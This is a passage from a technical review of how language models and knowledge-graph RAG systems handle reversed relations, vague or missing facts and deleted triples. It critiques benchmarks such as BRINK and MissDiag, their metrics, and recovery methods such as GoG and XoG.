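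Golovneva and colleagues' remedy is to train on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Another approach trains the model to fill in hidden parts of the text. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried this on fictional celebrities. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to 86.4% for BERT-Large, which reads text in both directions, and to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right but was given a masked copy of each sentence first. Accuracy fell back to 0% if training never hid the first entity, so the models needed training in predicting that entity.

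Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of each fact and its reverse. The two representations were far apart, and a simple classifier detected no distinctive link between them. The models seem to store the two directions separately, which would explain why editing one may leave the other unchanged.

Ma and colleagues partly fixed the failure on reverse questions without training the model on any reversed facts. They added sentences to the training data such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which contain no new information but change what the model learns. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from zero to about 50% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for names of three tokens. Some errors came from a shortcut in which the model copied the name from the question,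 answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

A model may also recognise a reverse answer that it can't produce. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, used this to train smaller models. To find a child c of parent p, they took a list of candidates and had larger models score each one in the direction they knew better:

$$\kappa(p,c) = \frac{1}{n_p}\log P(p \mid \text{“}c\text{'s parent is”})$$

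Here n_p is the number of tokens in the parent's name. For the actress Susana Dosamantes, this method correctly picked the singer Paulina Rubio as her child, whereas direct scoring of the children's names picked the actor Diego Luna. Smaller models trained on this method's answers were 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the best answers from direct scoring. Smaller models trained without any parent-to-child answers stayed below 3% accuracy, even with a method that masks tokens in any order.

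The easier direction also switched when the parent was the famous person, so a tester shouldn't assume that child-to-parent questions are always easier. Asking in both directions, using both open and yes-or-no questions, shows whether a model lacks the fact, can only recognise it, or can recall it in only one direction.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the reversal curse. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes it to the way transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent concepts, and presents a redesigned architecture that overcomes it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent evidence that reading in both directions doesn't eliminate it. According to *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026), the existing training remedies for reversal and for combining relations each address only one failure.

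### When the relation itself is vague

Some apparent contradictions come from the graph. For example, "Ireland" can mean the island or the state, and KonTest had taken it from a list of countries. The village of Kinawley is on the island but not in the state, because its county, like most of Ulster's counties, is in Northern Ireland. GPT-3.5's "no" may therefore have been correct. The chain fails because Ulster is only partly in the state, and "partly in" isn't transitive.

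Language models can be better at identifying a relation in one direction than in the other. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) gave five small open models sentences and asked for the relation between two entities in each direction. On the FewRel dataset, the average scores were 35.0 in one direction and 54.1 in the other. On the TekGen dataset, the scores did not differ significantly with the original names.

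One of their examples mentions Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The answer key gives the relation from Aage to Niels as "child", meaning that Aage is the child. But some of the prompts define "child" as a relation whose subject *has* the object as a child. That definition would make "father" the correct answer, so a model that followed it would be marked wrong.

Rewording a vague relation can make a true statement false. If a tester changes "interacts with warfarin" to "increases exposure to warfarin", for example, the statement remains true for fluconazole but not for aspirin. Woo and Rayz (2026) examine the graph for this kind of problem in *Probing Knowledge Graph Reliability and Semantic Coherence with Language Models*. They use embeddings to measure how stable a relation's meaning is across wordings, and ranking tasks to check whether models interpret it consistently. They find that graphs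 have both strengths and limitations for representing meaning. A tester could run similar checks before testing a model and drop any wording that changes the meaning.

Vague relations can't explain every failure. Berglund and colleagues invented descriptions that each applied to only one person, and models still failed the reverse questions. Unclear relations also tend to cluster, which makes them easier to find. In the 2025 IBM study, just 100 edges accounted for 48.8% of the disagreements about music genres. Many involved country and folk music, which some people treat as the same and others don't. A person can review 100 edges and remove the bad ones before calculating the final score.

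### When a missing edge is not a "no"

Negating a triple that is in the graph gives a statement that can safely be treated as false, such as "Warfarin does not interact with aspirin". But a triple missing from the graph may still be true. The small warfarin graph leaves out ibuprofen, so marking "no" as the correct answer to whether the two drugs interact would penalise a model for giving a correct warning.

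KonTest avoids the problem by testing only facts that are in the graph, which is why a model that always answers "yes" does so well. PretexEval and the IBM benchmark both include negative examples. Random negative examples, like those in PretexEval, will usually be false, because most pairs of entities have no connection. If a tester chooses plausible replacements to make the test harder, the negative examples are more likely to be true by accident, since similar drugs often share interactions.

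The effect of errors in the graph also depends on the metric. A wrong answer key distorts accuracy, but a model that answers both yes and no to equivalent questions is inconsistent whatever the truth is. In the 2025 IBM study, only about 15% of the cases where a model consistently disagreed with the graph involved the model asserting a missing edge. These cases make up roughly 0.3% of all clusters, so the overall results would barely change even if the models were right in every one.

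A tester can base negative questions on relations with complete lists. The WHO classification lists all the members of each group, so aspirin's absence from the vitamin K antagonists shows that the WHO doesn't class it as one. Drug interactions have no such list, so someone has to check each negative pair against other sources. For pairs with no settled answer, such as warfarin and many herbal products, the tester also needs to accept "unknown" as an answer.

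## Testing a model when facts are missing from its graph

A KG-RAG system can often answer a question by finding one triple and repeating it. If a tester deletes that triple, the system has to derive the answer from other triples, recall it from the model's weights or decline to answer. The tester's choice of triples to delete determines which of these the system can do, and therefore what the test measures.

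### Four ways to remove facts

In the six-triple warfarin graph, the answer to "Which larger group of drugs does warfarin's class belong to?" depends on two triples: warfarin belongs to the vitamin K antagonists, and these are a subclass of antithrombotic agents.

| Method | What the tester deletes | Effect on the warfarin question |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A fixed share of all triples | Deleting two of the six breaks the chain in 60% of cases |
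| Shortest path | A triple on a shortest path between the question's subject and the answer | Always breaks the chain, because there is no other path |
| Rule-based | A triple that other triples imply | If the graph also linked warfarin directly to antithrombotic agents, the tester could delete that link and leave the chain |
| By position | Triples near the subject or near the answer | Depends on the position and on how many triples go |

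Random deletion and shortest-path deletion are easy to program, but neither ensures that the remaining graph supports an answer. When it doesn't, a system that correctly replies that the answer isn't in the graph gets no credit under the usual scoring, while one that remembers the answer from training gets full marks. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GR-Agent*, object that this confuses missing knowledge with poor reasoning.

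### Random and shortest-path deletion

The same group had used both methods a few months earlier. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, tested three KG-RAG systems on two sets of questions about Freebase, WebQSP and the more complex CWQ. RoG plans a sequence of relations and then looks for matching paths, ToG lets a language model explore the graph step by step, and G-Retriever extracts a small, relevant part of the graph.

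They deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the triples at random. In a separate test, they found the shortest paths from each question's subject to its answer, picked one path at random and deleted one triple from it. Accuracy here is the average share of a question's correct answers that appear somewhere in the output:

| System and questions | Complete graph | 20% deleted at random | One path broken | No graph |
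|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
| RoG, CWQ | 57.5% | 53.2% | 53.0% | 35.4% |
| ToG, WebQSP | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| ToG, CWQ | 48.9% | 46.1% | 44.6% | 34.4% |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |
| G-Retriever, CWQ | 35.4% | 33.8% | 33.6% | 14.9% |

All three systems still did better with an incomplete graph than with none. Zhou and colleagues report each loss as a percentage of the original score, so RoG's "14.70%" on WebQSP is a fall of 11.3 points. Two of the percentages for ToG don't match its scores. Random deletion of 20% lowered its WebQSP accuracy by 5.8% of its original score, not the 3.42% in the paper, so the scores are safer to use.

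Lost evidence, rather than poor reasoning, could account for most of RoG's fall under random deletion. Suppose that every question depends on one triple and that, without it, RoG does no better than it would with no graph. The graph adds 26.3 points on WebQSP, so deleting 20% of the triples should lower the score by a fifth of that, or 5.3 points. The actual loss was 4.6. On CWQ the same calculation gives 4.4 points, and the actual loss was 4.3. Questions that need several triples would lose their support more often, which would make the expected loss larger, so RoG may have made some use of other evidence.

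The results for broken paths are harder to interpret. RoG lost 43% of the benefit it got from the graph on WebQSP, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems rely on particular paths instead of using alternative ones. But they didn't establish how many questions had a usable alternative path, and they acknowledge that some of the deleted triples may not be possible to infer from the remaining ones.

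Their case studies do include real failures, such as on a question asking which country Justin Bieber was born in. After they deleted (Justin Bieber, nationality, Canada), the graph still listed his birthplace as London, the Canadian city, and placed London in Canada. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario", which are correct places of birth but not countries.

The case studies also show that it is hard to decide what counts as an alternative path. Zhou and colleagues list a second path from Bieber to Canada through Stratford, where he had lived. Living in a country doesn't show that someone was born there, and neither does the deleted nationality triple. In another example, the path to Nigeria's time zone goes through Bauchi, one of its states. This works because Nigeria has a single time zone, but the same inference would fail for Canada, which has several.

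Other researchers delete a larger share of the evidence. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) uses a protocol from an earlier system, Generate-on-Graph. The tester randomly deletes 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the "crucial" triples, which lie on the path from the subject to the correct answer. The tester also deletes every other relation between the same pairs of entities, so that a triple with much the same meaning can't replace a deleted one. At 40%, a question that needs two triples would lose at least one about 64% of the time. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) still uses this protocol, at 20% and 40%.

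### BRINK: deleting facts that other facts imply

BRINK, short for Benchmark for Reasoning under Incomplete Knowledge, tries to keep every question answerable. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, delete a triple only if a general rule can recover it from triples that remain. They find the rules with AMIE3, a program that searches a graph for regularities of the form

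$$B_1 \land B_2 \land \dots \land B_n \Rightarrow H$$

The B's are the premises and H is the conclusion. An example is "if Y is a parent of X, and Z is a child of Y, then Z is a brother of X". This rule is often wrong, since Z could be a sister or even X. AMIE3 therefore calculates several measures of quality:

- *Support* is the number of conclusions in the graph for which the premises are in the graph too.
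- *Head coverage* is the support divided by the number of triples in the graph with the conclusion's relation.
- *Confidence* is the support divided by the number of cases in which the premises hold.

Suppose the premises of the brother rule hold for 200 pairs of people, the graph contains 150 "brother" triples, and 60 of those triples match one of the pairs. The support is 60, the head coverage is 60/150 = 0.40 and the confidence is 60/200 = 0.30. BRINK requires a head coverage of at least 0.1 and a confidence of at least 0.3, so this rule would just pass.

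The program also calculates a more lenient confidence that allows for gaps in the graph. It ignores pairs in which X has no recorded brother, because the graph may lack that information. If this leaves 120 of the 200 pairs, the lenient confidence is 60/120 = 0.50, above BRINK's threshold of 0.4.

The rest of the procedure has five steps:

1. For each rule, select up to 30 cases in which the graph contains both the premises and the conclusion. Delete the conclusion and keep the premises, making sure that no deletion removes a premise that another selected case needs.
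2. Have GPT-4 write a question from each deleted triple, with one of its entities as the subject and the other as the answer. Drop some questions if the same answer comes up too often.
3. Look up all the correct answers to each question in the original graph, since a person may have several brothers.
4. Replace the names of entities with random numbers, so that a model can't recall facts about them from training.
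5. Ask the questions with the complete graph and again with the incomplete one.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to three graphs. Family is a synthetic graph of relatives, FB15k-237 is a part of Freebase, and Wikidata5m comes from Wikidata:

| | Family | FB15k-237 | Wikidata5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples in the complete graph | 17,615 | 204,087 | 20,510,107 |
| Triples deleted | 1,830 (10.4%) | 5,904 (2.9%) | 32,101 (0.16%) |
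| Rules | 145 | 1,066 | 235 |
| Questions | 2,165 | 5,449 | 34,651 |
| Questions in the test set | 198 | 540 | 3,465 |

The figures for Wikidata5m don't fit the stated procedure. Deleting at most 30 triples for each of 235 rules would remove no more than 7,050, but the incomplete graph is missing 32,101. Either the limit for this graph was higher or the paper leaves out a step.

One of the Family questions is "Who is 139's brother?" The complete graph lists four brothers: 138, 205, 2973 and 2974. Zhou and colleagues deleted the triple linking 139 to 205, but kept the triples that record 139 as the father of 14 and 205 as an uncle of 14. The answer 205, which they call the hard answer, can still be inferred from these two triples using the rule that a child's father and uncle are brothers.

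Suppose a system names the other three brothers but misses 205. All of its answers are correct, so its precision is 1, and it found three of the four correct answers, so its recall is 0.75. The F1 score for the question combines the two:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 3}{3 + 4} \approx 0.86$$

The system also passes Hits@Any, which requires only one correct answer, but fails Hits@Hard, which requires the hard answer. Its F1 and Hits@Any scores are good even though it failed to make the one inference the question was written to test.

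Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the hard hits rate, which is Hits@Hard divided by Hits@Any. When a system misses the only correct answer to a question, that question adds nothing to either measure and so doesn't affect the ratio. If Hits@Any fell from 80% to 40% and Hits@Hard from 60% to 30%, the hard hits rate would be 75% both times, although the system had lost half of its correct answers. Hits@Hard should therefore be reported alongside the hard hits rate.

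### Faults in published scores

Zhou and colleagues also compared the metrics in earlier KG-RAG papers with the code that calculates them. The papers on RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever report Hits@1, which normally means that the system's top-ranked answer is correct, but the code for all three doesn't rank answers. The RoG and GNN-RAG code uses substring matching, so "not Barack Obama" would count as correct when the answer is Barack Obama.

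Zhou and colleagues found that studies defined "accuracy" just as inconsistently, with some requiring an exact match and others accepting a substring match. Researchers often copy scores from other papers, assuming they are comparable, so one lenient metric can distort many comparisons. Zhou and colleagues' own results for random and broken-path deletion also rely on substring matching.

Lenient scoring can make the effect of missing facts look smaller, though the effect is still visible. Zhou and colleagues rescored two systems with the permissive metrics. On the incomplete graph, RoG's Hits@1 fell from 69.5% to 63.0%, a loss of about 9% of the original score, while its permissive F1 fell from 44.0% to 33.2%, a loss of about 24%. PoG, a system that splits a question into smaller goals and revises its search as it goes, lost 21% of its Hits@1 score and 39% of its permissive F1.

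BRINK's stricter scoring also depends on how a program splits the output into separate answers, which it does at commas, spaces or line breaks "as appropriate". Splitting at spaces is harmless when the answers are numbers, but it would turn "New York" into two wrong answers. Anyone who reuses the code with names should check how it splits them.

### Results by system

*Explore-over-Graph* gives scores for several systems on the Wikidata5m part of BRINK, most of them from Zhou and colleagues' paper. These runs showed the real names of entities, not numbers. "Trained" means that the developers trained the system on BRINK's training questions:

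| System | Trained | F1, complete graph | F1, incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG and GNN-RAG | Yes | 0.78 to 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.68 |
| G-Retriever | Yes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| StructGPT | No | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| PoG | No | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| ToG | No | 0.64 | 0.32 |

StructGPT, which gives a language model functions for reading a graph, had the best score with the complete graph but lost half of that score when facts were missing. PoG and ToG also lost about half. RoG and GNN-RAG, which uses a neural network to pick candidate answers from the graph, lost between 14% and 21%. G-Retriever lost almost nothing, but only because it did badly with both graphs. Zhou and colleagues explain that it searches by text similarity and retrieves a lot of irrelevant material whether or not the graph is complete.

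The trained systems may do better partly because they were trained on questions from the same rules as the test questions. Zhou and colleagues divided the questions at random into training, validation and test sets, and Wikidata5m has 27,720 training questions but only 235 rules, an average of 118 questions per rule. A trained system may therefore have learned that a phone usually belongs to the same series as its successor, without getting better at working out unfamiliar connections. Reserving some rules for the test set would show how much of the advantage carries over to new rules.

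There is already a hint of overfitting on FB15k-237, where RoG recovered missing facts better than PoG for most kinds of rule but worse for symmetric relations such as "sibling", which only require reading a triple backwards. In the *GR-Agent* tests, which used GPT-4o-mini as PoG's language model, PoG's hard hits rate for symmetric rules was 50.0%. However, only 27 of the 1,066 rules are symmetric. If the 540 test questions were spread evenly over the rules, about 14 would involve a symmetric one, so a few answers could change this figure a lot.

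Restoring entity names raised scores markedly with both the complete and the incomplete graph. Freebase's official codes, such as /m/02mjmr for Barack Obama, helped barely more than random numbers did. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely heavily on memory when names are provided.

Memory is probably only part of the explanation, because names also make the supplied facts easier to use. A model that has never heard of Penelope Wilton can still tell from the names that she, and not "Marriage", could be somebody's spouse, which it couldn't tell from two numbers. Hiding names is a good way to prevent recall, but it makes the task harder than the one a deployed system faces, so a report should include the scores with numbers and with names.

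Zhou and colleagues also classified the errors and found that in about 70% of failures, the system hadn't retrieved any path that supported the answer. In the other 30%, it had retrieved such a path but answered incorrectly. For example, when asked who Ian Holm's spouse was, one system retrieved the triple (Ian Holm, spouse, Penelope Wilton) but answered "Marriage", apparently because it had also retrieved several unrelated triples about types of union. This question required no real inference, because the deleted triple was the same fact in the other direction.

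### Whether the answers can still be inferred

Zhou and colleagues say their procedure guarantees that a mined rule can recover every deleted triple. This is true in the sense that the rule's premises are still in the graph. But a confidence of 0.3 means that the graph may lack the rule's conclusion in as many as 70% of the cases where the premises hold. Some of those conclusions will be false, but others will be true facts that the graph omits, so the rule may be more reliable than its confidence suggests.

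In the question about 139's brother, the two remaining triples make 205 a reasonable guess but don't prove that he is the answer. An uncle of 14 could be the brother of 14's mother, which would make him the brother-in-law of 14's father, not his brother. Other triples, such as ones about shared parents, might show whether 205 is 139's brother, but the procedure doesn't require the graph to contain them.

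The paper's other examples are similar. In one, the Lumia 610 phone belongs to the Nokia Rise series because its successor, the Lumia 620, does. In another, the budget of the film *Annie Hall* is in US dollars because the film comes from the United States, which contains New York, whose economic output is reported in dollars. Both conclusions are plausible, but neither follows logically. A cautious system that did not draw them would lose points.

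Mined rules can also make a question look more complicated than it is. *GR-Agent* describes a question about which country Calvados is in as needing three steps: Calvados has Caen as its capital, Caen is the capital of Calvados, and France contains Calvados. The last step alone answers the question.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the questions were answerable by giving two language models the relevant path and the rule itself. The figures are the share of cases in which the model produced the deleted answer:

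| Graph | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 88% | 91% |
| FB15k-237 | 86% | 94% |
| Wikidata5m | 84% | 90% |

Testing a model with perfect evidence shows the best score it can be expected to reach. GPT-3.5-turbo, which powers the untrained systems in the BRINK paper, missed 16% of the Wikidata5m answers even with perfect evidence. StructGPT's F1 fell by 0.41 on that graph when facts were missing. The two measures aren't identical, but the large gap between them suggests that most of the fall comes from failing to find or use the evidence.

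The check is a much weaker test of whether the answers follow from the graph. A model given an unreliable rule and its premises can apply it as easily as a reliable one. The check also covers only conclusions that were true to begin with, because Zhou and colleagues deleted only triples that were in the graph. It would be more informative to give the model the paths without the rules and to include cases where the same rules lead to false conclusions.

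Zhou and colleagues tried confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and found that higher ones favoured some relations over others, while lower ones let in unreliable rules. A tester could keep a variety of relations by reporting results separately for low-confidence and high-confidence rules. For high-stakes uses such as drug interactions, it makes more sense to use only inferences that hold by definition, like the one in the warfarin question.

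### MissDiag: deleting facts by position

MissDiag examines which part of the evidence matters most. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, start with a question, its correct answers and a small graph of relevant triples. They keep the question and answers fixed and delete triples, or edges, in four ways:

- *Random* deletion gives every edge the same chance.
- *Source-context* deletion removes edges that touch the question's subject but not an answer.
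- *Relation-level* deletion groups the edges by relation and starts with the most common relation.
- *Answer-adjacent* deletion removes edges that touch an answer or one of its neighbours, starting with the closest.

The severity α sets the number of edges to remove. For a graph with n edges, where n is at least 2 and α is above 0, the budget is

$$\kappa(\alpha) = \min\big(n-1,\ \max(1, \text{round}(\alpha n))\big)$$

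At a severity of 0.3, a graph with 20 edges would lose six and a graph with two edges would lose one, which is half of its evidence. At least one edge always remains. The result for each question is its paired degradation, calculated separately for each type of deletion, severity and metric:

$$\delta_i(m,\alpha,\mu) = s_i(G) - s_i(\tilde{G})$$

Here, s is the system's score on question i, G is the full graph, G̃ is the graph after deletion of type m, and μ is the scoring metric. A negative value means the system did better with fewer edges.

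In the warfarin graph, a severity of 0.3 means removing two of the six edges. For the question about warfarin's larger group, answer-adjacent deletion would remove the link from vitamin K antagonists to antithrombotic agents and then the link from warfarin to its class, so the answer would disappear from the graph. Source-context deletion would remove two of the four edges that touch warfarin: its brand name, its interaction with aspirin, its use and its class. The class edge is needed to answer the question, so "context" can include essential evidence.

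Wang and colleagues compared 13 systems on 1,050 questions from the development set of KGQAGen-10k, a benchmark whose questions come with supporting triples. All four kinds of deletion were possible for every one of these questions. The table shows nine of the systems at a severity of 0.3. The last four columns are losses in F1 points, and negative numbers are gains:

| System | F1, full graph | Answer-adjacent | Source-context | Random | Relation-level |
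|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev | 80.8 | 11.9 | −1.2 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| NuTrea | 77.2 | 12.2 | −9.9 | 1.9 | −2.7 |
| NSM | 46.7 | 12.1 | −24.1 | 3.0 | −5.2 |
| StructGPT | 52.9 | 13.8 | −0.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| KG-GPT | 45.7 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| ToG | 79.5 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | 21.3 | 3.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | 17.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 13.3 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

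ReaRev, NuTrea and NSM are trained specifically to answer questions from graphs. StructGPT, KG-GPT and ToG all use Qwen2.5-7B as their language model. The last three rows show ordinary language models that receive the triples as text.

All 13 systems lost the most under answer-adjacent deletion, between 10.3 and 21.3 points. KG-GPT lost the fewest points, but it started with the lowest score and lost 23% of it, while ReaRev lost about 15% of its score and ToG about 14%. Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals in their main results, so differences of a point or less between systems may be noise.

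These losses are weak evidence of poor reasoning. Deleting the edges around an answer often removes the answer from the text given to the language models, because Wang and colleagues leave out any entity that has lost all its edges. A model then has to remember the answer or guess, so this kind of deletion mainly measures how much a system depends on seeing the answer in the supplied text.

Source-context deletion usually did little harm and sometimes improved results. NSM's score rose 24.1 points, from 46.7 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that edges around the subject can interfere with a model's use of the relevant ones. Their method of choosing edges may also contribute, because it uses the answer key to delete edges that lead from the subject to wrong answers and spare every edge that touches a correct one. This leaves fewer wrong candidates for a model like NSM, which picks its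 answer from the entities in the graph. Real gaps in a graph wouldn't follow the answer key, so NSM's gain is no reason to expect incomplete graphs to improve its results in practice.

Source-context deletion may also remove fewer edges than the other kinds. If the budget is three edges but only one qualifies, the program deletes just that one. The comparison between subject and answer would be more convincing if it covered only questions where every method deleted the same number of edges.

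Wang and colleagues repeated the test at severities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Answer-adjacent deletion was the most harmful at every level and its effect grew the fastest, while source-context losses barely changed. They also broke down the results at 0.3 for the four ordinary language models:

| Questions | Number | F1, full graph | Random loss | Answer-adjacent loss |
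|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 888 | 90.8 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Several correct answers | 163 | 54.5 | 10.4 | 30.2 |
| Small graph | 353 | 80.5 | 12.6 | 26.7 |
| Medium graph | 527 | 87.0 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| Large graph | 171 | 89.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 |

On questions with several answers, the models lost more than half of their score when edges near the answers were missing. These questions were much harder even with the full graph. Scores fell less on larger graphs, although the same severity removes more edges from them. This may be because other edges lead to the same answer, or because the models know more about the subjects of larger graphs. This test can't separate the two explanations.

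### What small graphs and small models leave untested

MissDiag supplies a small graph with each question, so a system doesn't have to search millions of triples. The plain Qwen2.5-7B model scored 85.3 with the triples pasted into its prompt, ahead of all six systems that add graph-reading steps to the same model. This doesn't show that such steps are useless, because they are meant for searching graphs too big to paste, and MissDiag leaves out most of that search. In BRINK, about 70% of the failures occurred during the search.

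MissDiag also shows the model entity names, and its main comparison doesn't include a run without a graph. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 64.0 after answer-adjacent deletion. Some of that score probably comes from answers that still had edges in the graph and some from the model's memory, but the proportions are unknown.

The language models in MissDiag have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models know more, so they may cope better with gaps or ignore the graph more often. *Explore-over-Graph* has some evidence from stronger models, using exact matching and the protocol that deletes 40% of the crucial triples:

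| Model and questions | No graph | ToG, complete graph | ToG, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1% | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7% | 85.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

The incomplete graph clearly helped in only one of the four rows, Claude Opus 4.8 on CWQ. In the other three, the model did about as well or slightly better with no graph. In the 2025 results, by contrast, even a damaged graph was better than none, perhaps because the newer models already know most of the answers. The deletion was also more severe than removing a random 20% of all triples. A run without a graph is therefore essential when testing a strong model. Otherwise a tester may think the graph produced answers that the model would have given anyway.

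All these tests create gaps artificially. *Explore-over-Graph* points out that real graphs cover entities unevenly and tend to lack facts about obscure ones. Language models are also least likely to recall facts about these entities. Deleting facts about Justin Bieber or warfarin may therefore make a system look safer than it would be with a rare disease, where both the graph and the model could lack the needed facts.

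### Reading a drop in the score

A system's score can fall after facts are deleted from the graph because evidence it needs is gone, because it fails to use the evidence that remains, or because of how its answers are matched to the reference answers. To tell these causes apart, a tester can take the questions that the system answered correctly with the complete graph but incorrectly with the incomplete one, and examine each wrong answer.

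Evaluators should first check whether the graph still contains enough evidence to answer the question, because that determines whether the correct response was to answer or decline. A program can search for remaining paths, and a person can judge whether any of them establishes the answer. If none does, the question belongs in a separate score that gives credit for declining. Including it in a reasoning score penalises the system for not knowing something the graph no longer contained.

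If the evidence is still in the graph, the tester can check what the system retrieved. If the necessary path is missing from the retrieved triples, the search failed. Otherwise, the tester can ask the question again with only that path in the prompt. A correct answer then suggests that irrelevant triples distracted the model, as they seem to have done in the question about Ian Holm's spouse. Another wrong answer suggests that the model can't make the inference, or that the path doesn't support it as well as the tester assumed.

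Answer matching is the easiest cause to check. When Wang and colleagues rescored the four ordinary language models by meaning instead of exact wording, none of the losses from deletion changed by more than about one point, so matching was not an important cause in that experiment. It could matter more in medicine, where many drugs have several names. It also matters when a metric accepts any mention of the answer, because a system that lists every entity it retrieved could then appear unaffected by the deletion.

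## Recovering from missing facts: inference, retrieved text, memory and refusal

If a graph lacks the edge that a question depends on, a KG-RAG system can look for another path, predict the edge from the rest of the graph, search for the fact in text, take it from the model's memory or decline to answer. Suppose the warfarin graph has lost (warfarin, interacts with, aspirin), and a user asks whether the two drugs interact:

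| Option | What it offers here | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Another path | A larger graph may show that both drugs are antithrombotic agents, which suggests a shared bleeding risk | Belonging to the same group doesn't prove that two drugs interact |
| Predicted edge | If the graph links aspirin to acenocoumarol, which is in warfarin's class, a program can infer the same link for warfarin | Similar drugs don't share every interaction, so some predicted edges are false |
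| Text | Warfarin's label lists aspirin, and the user can check it | The search may miss the label, or look for "aspirin" where the text has "acetylsalicylic acid" |
| Memory | Training text contains many warnings about this pair | The user gets no source, and for a rarer drug the model may invent the fact |
| Declining | It is true that the graph has no record of an interaction | The user may take this to mean that the combination is safe |

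### Another path through the graph

GR-Agent, which Zhou and colleagues built for incomplete graphs, gives a language model tools for finding indirect evidence. The model uses them to retrieve sequences of relations that start from the question's subject, select the promising ones and fill in the entities along them. If short sequences don't yield enough evidence, it can retrieve longer ones. For example, to find Justin Bieber's brother without a "brother" triple, it can follow "parent" and then "son" to reach Jaxon Bieber. The same sequence also leads back to Justin, so the model still has to judge which result answers the question.

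With GPT-4o-mini as its language model, GR-Agent did better than the other untrained systems on the Family and FB15k-237 graphs. On FB15k-237, its hard hits rate for symmetric rules was 63.6%, compared with 50.0% for PoG. GR-Agent's rate was 43.5% for rules in which one relation implies a broader one. It did worse than RoG, a trained system, on rules that chain several relations.

GR-Agent's instructions tell the model that graphs are always incomplete and that it must rely on indirect evidence when there is no direct triple. They don't mention declining to answer. Every question in the test has an answer, so the test can't measure how often GR-Agent would infer a false fact, such as an interaction between two drugs that only share a class.

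### The model as a source of triples

Xu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Generate-on-Graph*, introduced the practice of letting the language model write the missing triples itself. Their system, GoG, works in a loop. One of their examples asks for the time zone of the area where Apple has its headquarters, using a graph that lacks Cupertino's time zone:

1. *Thinking.* The model splits the question up and decides to find the headquarters first.
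2. *Searching.* The system follows the "headquarter" relation from Apple to Cupertino. A search around Cupertino finds no time zone, but it does find that the city is in California and borders Palo Alto.
3. *Generating.* The system gives the model the most relevant triples found so far. The model proposes missing triples several times, then checks its proposals and keeps those it considers most likely to be true, here (Cupertino, time zone, Pacific Standard Time).

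The same model proposes and checks the triples, so it may accept a false triple that it generated itself. If the model outputs "unknown", GoG searches one edge further instead of declining to answer.

With GPT-4 and 40% of the crucial triples deleted, GoG answered 60.4% of CWQ questions and 80.3% of WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 55.6% and 75.7% for GPT-4 without a graph. Most of this gain may not come from the generated triples. In a test that appears to have used Qwen-1.5-72B, GoG scored 48.6% on CWQ without the generating step and 50.6% with it. The paper also reports a score of 49.2% for the full system with that model at the same level of deletion, so the 2.0-point benefit of the generating step is not much larger than the 1.4-point difference between two runs of the full system.

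GoG also has trouble when very little of the evidence remains. With 80% of the crucial triples deleted, GoG with GPT-3.5 scored 34.4% on CWQ, lower than the 38.8% GPT-3.5 scored without a graph. Excluding answers that were correct under another name, Xu and colleagues found that most errors were hallucinations, in which the model accepted an answer that its evidence didn't support.

### Predicting the edge from graph structure

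The alternative is to predict missing edges from patterns in the graph. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a graph about COVID-19. Remdesivir and chloroquine both have an "inhibits" edge to the virus, so the paper's program groups them and copies each drug's remaining edges to the other. This produces a valid triple, that remdesivir treats the virus, and an invalid one, that chloroquine affects MERS. The program therefore filters the candidate triples with an embedding model and then has a language model check those that remain.

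XoG, the system in *Explore-over-Graph*, makes such predictions while it answers a question. Its steps are:

1. The language model divides the question into smaller ones and keeps track of which it has answered.
2. The system lists the relations attached to the current entity and adds others that are common for entities of that type. The language model picks the useful ones. There are about 98 candidates per question, so the system divides them into groups at random, lets the model choose from each group, and then has it choose again from the merged results. Groups of 30 worked best.
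3. For each chosen relation, a graph embedding model scores possible entities at the other end and keeps the highest-ranked ones. A small language model removes candidates that don't fit the question if the list is long.
4. The main language model selects from the remaining entities and decides whether the path now answers the question. If it doesn't, the system continues from the selected entities.

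The score for a relation r at an entity e of type t is

$$\psi(r \mid e) = \frac{F[t,r]}{\sum_k F[t,k]}$$

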